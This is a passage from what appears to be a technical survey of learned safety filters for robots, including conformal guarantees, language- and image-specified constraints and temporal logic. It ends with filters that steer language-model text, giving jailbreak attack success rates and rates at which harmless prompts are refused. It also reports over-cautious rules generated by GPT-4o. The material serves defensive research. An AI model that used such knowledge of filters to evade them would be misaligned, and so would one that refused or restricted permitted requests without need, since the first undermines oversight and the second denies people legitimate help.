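| Tilt | Bottle | Safe | Spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | full | 40 | 0 |
| Small | empty | 40 | 0 |
| Medium | full | 20 | 10 |
| Medium | empty | 30 | 0 |
| Large | full | 0 | 30 |
| Large | empty | 30 | 0 |

A camera can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so its latent states form only three cells, one for each tilt. The cells for medium and large tilts both contain spills. A filter that allows no spills has to refuse every tilt in those two cells, including 80 safe ones, so the overlap is 80/160, or 50%. Adding a touch sensor separates full bottles from empty ones and gives six cells. The only safe tilts that then share a cell with a spill are the 20 medium tilts of a full bottle, and the overlap falls to 12.5%.

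The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If all ten spills at medium tilt happened in the upper half of that range, splitting the cell in two would reduce the overlap. If the cells were so small that each contained only one recorded action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it isn't a fixed property of an encoder.

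### Three ways to train the encoder

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and the filter can replace a push with braking. The ball's position and speed are always available as numbers, but a block placed at random in the maze appears only in the camera image.

The first filter used the latent state of an ordinary world model, trained to predict its own next latent state. The second used the same kind of world model, trained with the safety labels as an additional objective. The third used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. All three filters were calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards.

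| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The ordinary world model received images that showed the block, but its latent state had lost the block. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter built on the ordinary world model treated both scenes alike in every pair. The filter built on the separate encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

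Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. (In this planner test, that filter used a different classifier, which refused 19.4% of safe actions.)

The ordinary world model's filter refused only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96–97%. This is consistent with the proof because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell and the calibrated filter may accept a few hazards. Lost information doesn't explain all the differences in the table. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the exact positions of the ball and the block, more than it did with the separate encoder. An encoder trained on safety labels seems to preserve the relevant facts and make them easier to use. The comparison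 covers one maze and one type of world model.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Mootz and colleagues state the conformal guarantee for their filters as

P(the filter accepts the action | the action is a hazard) ≤ δ.

The probability covers both the random choice of calibration examples and the new hazard, so an unlucky set of calibration examples can give a threshold that misses new hazards with probability greater than δ.

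The guarantee also applies only to the average across all kinds of hazard. In the maze, the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 1.8% of hazards overall, which met the guarantee, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The overall rate was low because most hazards involved walls, which the filter could avoid by using the ball's position.

The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of hazards. If a base policy proposes ten hazards during a task and the filter has an independent 2% chance of accepting each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Refusing a hazard helps only if the fallback policy works, and Mootz and colleagues have to assume separately that it does.

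A strict guarantee requires many recorded failures. For a limit of δ, the calibration set must contain at least 1/δ − 1 of them, which is 49 for a limit of 2% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. Failures are easy to collect in a simulated maze but could be expensive to collect with real eggs or wineglasses.

The most important condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the new hazard and the calibration hazards must be equally likely to have occurred in any order. This fails if the robot encounters new objects or a different kind of surface. It can also fail when only the base policy changes, because another policy may propose hazards that are harder for the filter to recognise. Unlike a classical safety filter's guarantee, which holds for any base policy, a conformal guarantee depends on the source of its calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes and left extending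 the guarantee to pushes proposed by a planner for future work.

The filter itself can break the condition too. Once it intervenes, the robot may enter situations that never occurred in the calibration recordings.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A world model can also make bad predictions in situations its training data didn't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that drives into a region missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the region as harmless.

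Their solution is to add unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They train an *ensemble* of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty u measures how much these predictions disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H again measures uncertainty. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, even though the outcome is random. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, u is large, which suggests that the training data weren't enough to determine the right prediction.

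The new margin function is

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }, with κ > 0,

so a state counts as a failure if the classifier recognises one or if u exceeds the threshold ε. With this margin, the safety Bellman equation also keeps the robot out of states from which it could no longer avoid unfamiliar situations. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot can halt and wait for a person.

Seo and colleagues also use conformal calibration to choose ε, but with a different guarantee. Nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar situations, so they calibrate on familiar ones. In their simulations, with a probability of at least 95%, at least 95% of the steps in a familiar run should fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar situations.

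In a simulated task, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting conditions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter, and 20% with the uncertainty-aware filter. The uncertainty-aware filter replaced 38% of the proposed actions and left 8% of runs unfinished, while the ordinary filter replaced 7% and left 1% unfinished.

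On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter, but in only 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. Because all the replayed sequences had originally ended in failure, the test doesn't measure how often the filter would interfere with good play.

The uncertainty-aware filter's advantage over an ordinary filter depends on how much the training data leave out. In a test with a simulated car, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 drives that stayed out of danger with a varying number of random drives. With ten random drives, balanced accuracy (the average of a filter's accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 79% for the ordinary filter and 93% for the uncertainty-aware one. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

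### Learning from wrong predictions

An ensemble can miss a mistake if all its networks make the same one. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone. The training drives contained no such zone. Inside it, the networks' predictions still agreed, so the uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

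Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. After each step, they compare the latent state ẑ that the world model predicted with the latent state z that the encoder infers from the new observation. The distance between them, e = ‖z − ẑ‖, rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter uses recent errors to draw a ball around its next prediction and judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value anywhere in the ball. A method called *adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. It aims for a fixed share α of errors to exceed the radius and updates a working level after each step:

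αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is chosen so that a fraction 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors fall below it. With Cao and Bansal's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each step without a miss raises the level by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

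This update controls the long-run share of misses without assuming exchangeability, so it continues to work when conditions change. However, Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. The cap comes from calibration recordings, and their combined guarantee therefore needs exchangeability after all. It states that, with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal,

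share of misses in T steps ≤ α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT),

where α_traj and α_cal are the error rates allowed when choosing the cap. In their test on a real robot, both were 0.25. For a run of 100 steps, which takes just under seven seconds, the formula promises only that at most 62% of errors will exceed the radius, in at least 75% of runs. It says nothing directly about how often the robot fails.

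Cao and Bansal's experiments are more encouraging than their guarantee. In one, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they replayed missed throws with the camera images delayed by ten steps, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of three other filters, one of which was the uncertainty-aware filter. In a simulation where an arm had to carry a globe past a vase, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures once they disturbed the model, but it often stalled because it classed so many states as unfamiliar.

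The method can react only after an error appears, which may be too late if the first error causes the failure. It also depends on what the encoder captures. If a camera can't show the temperature of wax, both the predicted and the inferred latent states may omit it, and the distance between them could stay small while the wax burns.

### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

The robust filter that Seo and Bajcsy tested on fried eggs prepares for bad outcomes before they happen. During training, an adversary changes the world model's predictions to make failure more likely, and the fallback policy learns to cope:

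V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of min over f′ of E[V(z′)] }

The adversary chooses f′, an altered distribution over next latent states, under two restrictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between f′ and the original prediction, which measures how much the two distributions differ, must stay within a set limit. The altered distribution must also rarely produce latent states unlike those in the training data. Conformal calibration sets both limits.

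In a simulation, unseen disturbances pushed a car off course. With the calibrated limits, the filter classed 6.6% of unsafe states as safe and 2.3% of safe states as unsafe. Halving the permitted distance raised missed unsafe states to 27.1%, and doubling it raised false alarms to 73.3%. Without the restriction on unfamiliar states, false alarms reached 75.9% because the adversary could produce physically impossible failures.

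Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful demonstrations of the simulated block-sliding task, each under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounce. Without a filter, only 10 avoided failure under all 20 combinations. An ordinary latent filter raised this to 11, and the robust filter raised it to 77. Over all the replays, the robust filter reduced failures from 47% to 11%, but most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks, so the share of completed tasks rose only from 33% to 34%.

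The adversary can only choose among outcomes that the world model can represent. For example, if no recording shows an egg sticking to the spatula, the filter may not account for that outcome.

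## Can people state new constraints in pictures or words?

A value function applies to only one failure set, because it solves the safety Bellman equation for that set's margin function. Suppose a robot sweeping candy across a table has to keep it out of the left corner in the morning but collect it there in the afternoon. A latent safety filter trained on the morning's rule would stop the robot from doing the afternoon's task.

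A user can enlarge or shrink an existing failure set without retraining, because shifting every margin by the same amount shifts V by that amount too. For instance, lowering the limit for the cup of water from 250 to 240 ml subtracts 10 from every margin and every value. Replacing the failure set with a different one requires a different V.

Designers can handle new constraints in two ways. They can make the constraint c an input, so that V(z) becomes V(z; c), and train on many constraints at once. Or they can turn each new rule into an explicit condition and have the filter compute what is safe while the robot is running.

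### A picture of what should not happen

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify a constraint with a photograph, such as one of sweets in the left corner. The world model's encoder turns the photograph into a latent state z_c, and the margin becomes

l(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c)).

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A state counts as a failure if l is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.8, a state counts as a failure if the similarity is at least 0.8.

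P is a small network called the projector. It is needed because two images can be close in the world model's latent space for reasons unrelated to the constraint. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on pairs of images so that its similarity scores matched scores they had calculated from the objects' positions.

They chose the threshold δ by conformal calibration, using held-out pairs that a user would regard as showing the same failure. With an error rate of 10%, a new such pair has at least a 90% chance of meeting the threshold. They trained the value function on runs imagined by the world model, as in an ordinary latent filter, but each run used a random image from the recordings as its constraint.

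In a simulated car test, the correct unsafe sets were computed on a grid. The filter's balanced accuracy across 50 constraint images was 94.2%, but it fell to 75.5% without the projector. An ordinary latent filter, trained and tested on a single obstacle, reached 96.5%. The two filters' fallback policies were about equally good, avoiding failure from 92.4% and 90.8% of starting states, respectively.

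The projector can also discard too much information. When the value function received only projected states, its fallback policy succeeded from just 50.4% of starting states. The projector had learned to compare positions and dropped the car's heading, which matters for steering.

A person remotely controlled a real robot arm to sweep chocolates with a brush, while the filter kept the chocolates away from the region in the photograph. Agrawal and colleagues compared their filter with three ordinary latent filters, each trained for one region. When they supplied a photograph of a place between two of these regions, only their filter recognised the new danger.

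*AnySafe* accepts a narrower range of constraints than its name suggests. The constraint image has to resemble something in the world model's training data, and training also determines what counts as similar to it. A photograph of chocolates in a corner could mean "no chocolates here", "no clutter here" or "no more than five chocolates on the table", but a projector trained on positions can represent only a rule about position. Calibration covers only the similarity measure, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in the learned value function are small.

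### A sentence as an input

People can use words to name the object a constraint applies to. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one value function on sentences such as "avoid the milk box". They used the encoder from π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. The encoder combines two camera views, the sentence and the robot's position into a latent state of 2,048 numbers.

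Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation. In Safe Grab, an arm moves a block to a goal without touching the named objects, and in Safe Wipe it wipes dirt off a table under the same restriction. In Stack Blocks, it must pick up coloured blocks in a set order. The base policy ignores the constraint in all three tasks. For comparison, they also trained a filter that received exact object positions and a coded constraint instead of images and a sentence, and a separate camera-based filter for each constraint.

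| Task and measure | No filter | One filter, exact positions | One filter, cameras and sentence | Separate filters, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% | 56% |
| Safe Grab: block reaches goal | 100% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Safe Wipe: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% | 58% |
| Safe Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
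| Three blocks: stack finished | 0% | 48% | 52% | 34% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% | 50% |
| Four blocks: stack finished | 0% | 14% | 0% | 2% |

A single filter for all constraints often did as well as separate ones, which is encouraging for the idea of a general filter. But it gave weak protection. In Safe Grab, the arm still hit a forbidden object in almost half the runs, and it delivered the block far less often. Poor vision can't fully explain the collisions, since the filter with exact positions allowed just as many. Videos of the failures show the arm jittering in front of an obstacle because the base policy keeps following its plan, or backing away from one obstacle into another. Camera images also don't always show whether the arm is touching an object or just passing in front of it.

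A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding every object, without using the sentence. Tabbara and colleagues therefore placed two objects in each scene, named only one as forbidden, and steered the arm towards each in turn. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%, so the sentence clearly had an effect.

With objects absent from the filter's training, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52% and 60%. The gap between forbidden and permitted objects shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, so the filter barely distinguished them. The filter worked better with unfamiliar colours. When two of them appeared among three blocks, the arm followed the prescribed order in 82% of runs, though with four blocks the rate fell from 64% to 44%.

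These sentences also follow fixed templates. The filter can swap one object for another in a rule like "avoid the bottle", but Tabbara and colleagues haven't shown that it can handle a different type of rule, such as "don't spill the wine".

### Can a vision-language model recognise the failure?

Training a filter on a constraint stated in words requires a margin for that constraint. Tabbara and colleagues calculated their margins from distances in the simulator, which works for "avoid the bottle" but would be much harder for "don't leave the container unstable". They therefore tested Nakamura and colleagues' suggestion of letting vision-language models label the failures.

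Eleven models were tested on 500 observations, half of them failures. Each observation combined a view of the scene with one from the robot's wrist, and the question named the objects the robot must not disturb. Moving, tilting or touching a named object counted as a failure.

| Model | Failures recognised | Safe observations recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
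| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 53.6% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.8% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

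The best model overall missed 43.6% of the failures, and four models labeled almost everything safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most failures but also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe observations. A value function trained on such labels would inherit their errors. Tabbara and colleagues think the models might provide rough training labels but cannot yet be used to define a filter's failure set.

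Some of the errors may come from the task itself, because a slight displacement is hard to see in pictures of a single moment. This is another form of the estimation gap in the wax experiment. The results may also date quickly, since Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 already has a successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Tsai and colleagues cite. Newer work covers related abilities. *FailBench* (2026) examines how reliably vision-language models judge whether a robot has completed its task, and *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) studies warnings before anything has gone wrong.

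### From "above the laptop" to an inequality

A language model can also write the rule once and leave enforcement to conventional control. Brunke and colleagues did this for the robot arm that must not carry water over a laptop. The user doesn't have to state the rule, because the language model infers it from the objects in the scene.

The system combines 50 to 200 camera images into a three-dimensional map, in which each object is a labelled cloud of points. It then queries GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, about one object and one spatial relationship at a time, repeating each query and taking the majority answer. For a cup of water and a laptop, the resulting constraints forbid the cup from being above the laptop, require "caution" near the laptop, and assign "constrained rotation" to the cup.

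To convert "above" into geometry, the program copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. A function g of the gripper's position x is 1 on this surface, less than 1 inside it and more than 1 outside. The barrier function and its condition are

h(x) = g(x) − 1 and dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

This is the continuous-time version of the barrier condition for the cup of water. The function α sets how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 with "caution".

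As a simplified example, suppose the forbidden region is 40 cm wide and the gripper approaches it from the side, level with its centre. If x is the distance from the centre in metres, a suitable function is h = (x/0.2)² − 1. At 40 cm, h is 3 and the gripper may approach at up to 45 cm per second, or 11 cm per second with caution. At 30 cm, the limits are about 10 and 3 cm per second. At 20 cm, h is zero and the gripper may not move any closer. The filter searches 45 times per second for the joint velocities closest to the proposed ones that satisfy this limit and all the others.

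Brunke and colleagues tested eight combinations of scenes and objects, with five remote-controlled movements each. For a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated at least one constraint during 59% of the time steps without a filter, and 42% with a filter that covered only collisions and joint limits. With the semantic filter, the arm violated no constraints in any of the 40 runs. They counted violations of the rules in the system, so a danger that GPT-4o did not identify would not be counted.

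Brunke and colleagues measured the quality of the rules separately, on a set of more than 50 constraints. When asked for all the rules at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of the rules it proposed were correct. With separate questions, these figures rose to 99% and 60%. The other 40% of proposed rules were unnecessary, which makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. They also adjusted the prompt on this dataset until they were satisfied, so the figures for new kitchens could be lower.

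The barrier guarantee assumes a static scene, an accurate map and direct control of the joint velocities. Under these assumptions, standing still always satisfies the condition because h stays constant. But a real arm that stops abruptly could still spill the water. The instruction to keep the cup upright offers little protection because the filter treats it only as a penalty, which it can trade off against staying close to the commanded action.

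### Instructions to a moving robot

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, start from what a person says to a wheeled robot. GPT-4o fills in a short form with the type of rule, the object, a distance and speed limits. "Maintain 0.25 m margin from cars" thus becomes the failure set

distance to the nearest car − 0.25 m ≤ 0.

For "move slowly near the sofa", the margin is the speed limit minus the current speed. For vaguer instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", the filter takes the larger of the distance and speed margins, so the robot may either keep its distance or slow down. When several instructions apply, the filter takes the smallest of their margins, because the robot has to obey them all.

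No stored value function could cover every such combination, so at each step the filter simulates randomly varied control sequences and keeps the one whose lowest margin is highest. A new instruction therefore takes effect as soon as the robot locates the object. The simple switching version takes about 2 milliseconds per step, and a version that looks for the closest safe action takes about 10.

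GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Feng and colleagues then ran five simulated trials per instruction and compared their filter with one that only avoided obstacles.

| Type of instruction | Obeyed, obstacle filter | Obeyed, language filter | Obeyed and reached goal, language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath an object | 80% | 100% | 92% |
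| Keep a distance | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly | 17% | 93% | 90% |
| Combined instructions | 33% | 93% | 73% |
| Vague instructions | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The simulation supplied perfect position estimates and noise-free sensors. In a hardware test in a cluttered office, the robot also obeyed "don't go under the standing desk" despite noisy depth images, but Feng and colleagues describe only this one instruction on hardware. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because the filter looks only a limited time ahead and random sampling can miss a safe manoeuvre. The limited look-ahead is less risky for a wheeled robot, which can usually brake within a few steps.

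### Rules about order

Under the rule "Don't enter the worksite until you have your safety gear", whether entering is a failure depends on what happened earlier, so a fixed set of forbidden positions can't express the rule. In Stack Blocks, Tabbara and colleagues handled this by changing the sentence after each block, with the simulator reporting when a stage was complete. *Temporal logic* puts the order into the rule itself with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

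Each rule has a *robustness score*, which is zero or more exactly when a run satisfies the rule. The score for "always q" is the lowest value of q over time, and the score for "eventually r" is the highest value of r. Ordinary safety is the special case of "always q" where q is the margin function.

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) show in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* why computing a value function for each part of a rule and taking the minimum can go wrong. Suppose a parcel is on an island in a pool. A robot can reach the parcel by driving through the water, and it can stay dry by not moving. Both value functions are positive, so their minimum is too, but no single course of action reaches the parcel and keeps the robot dry.

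Their solution gives the parts of a rule an order of calculation. If a robot has to visit several places, it must first reach one of them from which it can still complete the rest. The value of "the rest" becomes part of the goal for the current stage, and each stage has the equation

V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } },

where q is the safety margin and r is zero or more when the robot has reached a suitable goal. The inner maximum lets the robot count a goal now or continue to a better one, and the outer minimum records any danger on the way. For N goals this takes 2^N − 1 value functions, which is 7 for three goals and 1,023 for ten. Sharpless and colleagues train a neural network to approximate them all together.

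*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) turns these values into a safety filter. Its failure set contains *histories* from which the robot can no longer satisfy the rule. The filter allows an action if some continuation would still satisfy the rule, and otherwise switches to the best available action. The paper proves that a rule that is satisfiable at the start remains satisfiable, whatever the base policy proposes.

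But a robot can keep a task possible forever without doing it. If it has to reach a charger eventually and can always get there in one step, waiting is acceptable at every step, and the robot may never charge. The proof that the robot satisfies the rule therefore requires a deadline on every "until" or "eventually". With a deadline of 60 steps and a charger 10 steps away, the filter can let the robot wait for 50 steps before intervening.

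So and colleagues demonstrated the filter with two simulated agents on a grid and with a small drone. A filter that enforced only the safety part left the agents deadlocked, while the full filter led them to complete the task. Both demonstrations included some requirements without deadlines, so the theorem about deadlines doesn't apply to them. The theory also assumes exactly known dynamics. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) addresses the harder case with an opponent.

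### What the user supplies and what the proof covers

| Form of the constraint | User supplies | Designers prepare | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | an image of the outcome to avoid | a world model and examples of similar failures | a minimum chance of recognising a failure, but none for the value function |
| Sentence as an input | a sentence that fits a training template | a margin for every training constraint | none |
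| Sentence turned into a condition | an ordinary instruction, or just the scene | an object map, rule templates and a motion model | for barrier functions, the written condition holds if the map and model are correct; for sampling, none |
| Temporal-logic rule | a formula | exact dynamics and a margin for each term | the rule stays satisfiable, and the robot satisfies it if every "until" has a deadline |

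For constraints given as pictures, Agrawal and colleagues calibrate how well the failure set matches what a person means, but they can't prove that the robot will stay out of it. Brunke and colleagues use barrier functions to prove that the robot stays out of the region that GPT-4o and the map define, but not that this region matches what the person meant. Temporal logic has the same limitation, since someone first has to translate the constraint into a formula. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that language models could do this translation too.

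An explicit rule at least lets a person check the translation. If someone asks a robot to keep well away from the cars and the form lists 0.25 metres, they can correct the number before the robot moves. A user can't check a list of 2,048 numbers this way, so they may discover the misunderstanding only when the robot hits something.

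## Can a filter keep a language model's text from turning harmful?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For a safety filter, the state is the text so far (x), the action is the next token (t), and the next state is the text with that token added (x ⊕ t).

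A language model is easier to observe and simulate than a robot. A filter can read the whole text without error and run the model to see what it would write next. It can also stop generation or delete tokens before anyone reads them. *RBCBF*, a recent method, rolls the text back when risk has built up and then continues under a barrier condition. The failure set is hard to define because no formula separates harmful text from harmless text, so researchers use a trained classifier's score as the margin function.

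### Filtering tokens

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied a control barrier function to the choice of each token. Their filter computes the classifier's score h for the text with a candidate token added, and allows the token only if

h(x ⊕ t) ≥ ρ h(x), with 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1.

This is the barrier condition from the cup of water example, with ρ = 1 − γ. If ρ is 0, the filter is a blocklist that rejects any token that would make the score negative. If ρ is 1, it rejects any token that would lower the score. After rejecting tokens, the filter rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

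A later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), aimed for positive text and defined h as the classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". Meta's Llama 3 continued 50 openings from Reddit posts, all chosen because the model had previously continued them with non-positive text. Another language model rated the results.

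| ρ | Positiveness | Naturalness | Tokens rejected per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 0 (blocklist) | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 | 0.548 |

With ρ = 1, one text ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". The classifier gave it a high score, but it is nonsense. The barrier's advantage over a blocklist is also uncertain. In the 2024 experiment, the barrier rejected fewer tokens (138 or 162 per text, against 210), but in the later experiment the settings between 0 and 1 rejected from 299 to 575, against 368 for the blocklist.

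The filter applies a classifier trained on complete texts to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might block at "clumsy". They therefore tested a version that evaluates three tokens at a time. It produced only positive texts, even when it chose between just two acceptable candidates, whereas a method that took the better of two candidates failed in 30% of cases.

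Neither paper proves that an acceptable token always exists. The program works down the vocabulary until it has found 30 acceptable tokens, but it could reach the end without finding any, just as no safe action is left when the cup is at 245 ml and the tap is running.

### Predicting how a completion will go

To look further ahead, a filter needs a value function. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, trained one on the model's latent state, which researchers usually call the *hidden state*. Theirs is the list of numbers z that the model's 20th layer computes for the latest token. The margin is

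l(z_t) = 0.5 − (probability that the text up to token t is offensive),

where the probability comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The value is the lowest margin over the rest of the completion:

V(z_t) = min{ l(z_t), l(z_{t+1}), …, l(z_T) }.

Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks its most probable token, so each state has only one continuation. The training rule is the latent safety filter's discounted Bellman equation without the maximum over actions.

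Because the maximum is missing, V < 0 means that the text will become offensive if nobody intervenes, whereas in a collision filter it means that no action can prevent failure. But a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, might not write the offensive text.

Karnik and Bansal's discount factor of 0.99 limits how early the warning can come. If the classifier rates a text as entirely inoffensive until an insult and entirely offensive afterwards, V is negative only within 68 tokens of the insult. In the experiments, the warnings came 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average.

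The value function flagged 98% of the Llama 2 completions that became offensive, but also 25% of those that didn't. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts that tend to provoke harmful answers, 14% of Llama 2's completions were offensive. At these error rates, about six in ten alarms on those prompts would be false. A simpler version, trained only on whether the finished text was offensive, flagged 96% of offensive completions and 16% of the others, but usually gave its warning later.

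When V falls to a threshold, the filter tries random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest V. If V were exact, finding a change that made it positive would prove that the failure was avoidable. The changes can be large, although Karnik and Bansal call them minimal. For the model Qwen2-1.5B, the search allows changes of length up to 100, while the longest hidden state at the layer being changed has length 80.

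Karnik and Bansal tested five models on prompts that had led to offensive text. With steering, 54% to 85% of the new completions were inoffensive, depending on the model. Over all prompts, the share of inoffensive completions rose from 92.0% to 96.8% for Qwen2-1.5B, but only from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b. On the prompts that needed steering, the filter's responses were less closely related to the prompt than those of two earlier steering methods. In one example, the filter replaced a violent continuation with a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

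Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to define the failure set and to judge the results, so these figures measure how well the filter avoids text that the classifier labels harmful. The test prompts included known attempts to provoke harmful answers, but the study did not test attackers who adapt to the filter, which Karnik and Bansal left for future work.

### Correcting the hidden state

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also changes the hidden state, but calculates the change from a barrier function instead of searching for it. It trains neural networks to give hidden states from harmless responses a score h of at least zero, and those from harmful responses a negative score. Every token of a harmful response counts as harmful in training, even in an innocent opening, so the score can partly reflect where a response is heading.

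Their filter, BarrierSteer, uses a very simple local model, in which the correction is the hidden state's rate of change:

dz/dt = u.

Taking one token as one unit of time, the model's own step is z_t − z_{t−1}. If the new state has a negative score, the filter looks for the step u closest to this one that satisfies

∇h(z_t) · u + α h(z_t) ≥ 0,

and replaces z_t with z_{t−1} + u. Here ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a single constraint, the answer is a formula:

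u = (z_t − z_{t−1}) + λ ∇h(z_t), with λ = max{ 0, −[∇h(z_t) · (z_t − z_{t−1}) + α h(z_t)] / ‖∇h(z_t)‖² }.

Suppose a step would lower h from 0.1 to −0.2, and α is 0.01. The condition requires the step to raise h by at least 0.002 instead. If h is roughly linear nearby, the filter leaves h at about 0.102.

To enforce several constraints together, Tran and colleagues merge their scores h₁, …, h_K into one:

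H(z) = −(1/κ) ln( e^{−κh₁(z)} + … + e^{−κh_K(z)} ).

H is never higher than the lowest individual score, so H ≥ 0 ensures that every constraint holds. H can be lower than that score by at most ln(K)/κ, which makes the filter slightly more cautious than necessary. With 14 constraints and κ = 100, this bound is about 0.026.

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected step satisfies the barrier condition for H, which keeps the state in the learned safe region under the local model. But the local model leaves out most of what a language model does. In it, the filter can set the hidden state to any value, whereas the real next state depends on the next token and the rest of the text. They use the approximation for only one step and check again at every token.

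They tested the filter on harmful requests that were not in its training data. They combined these requests with nine known attack methods, which were in the training data, and with an adaptive attack that searches for prompts that work against the defended model. Each table cell gives the figure without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
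|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
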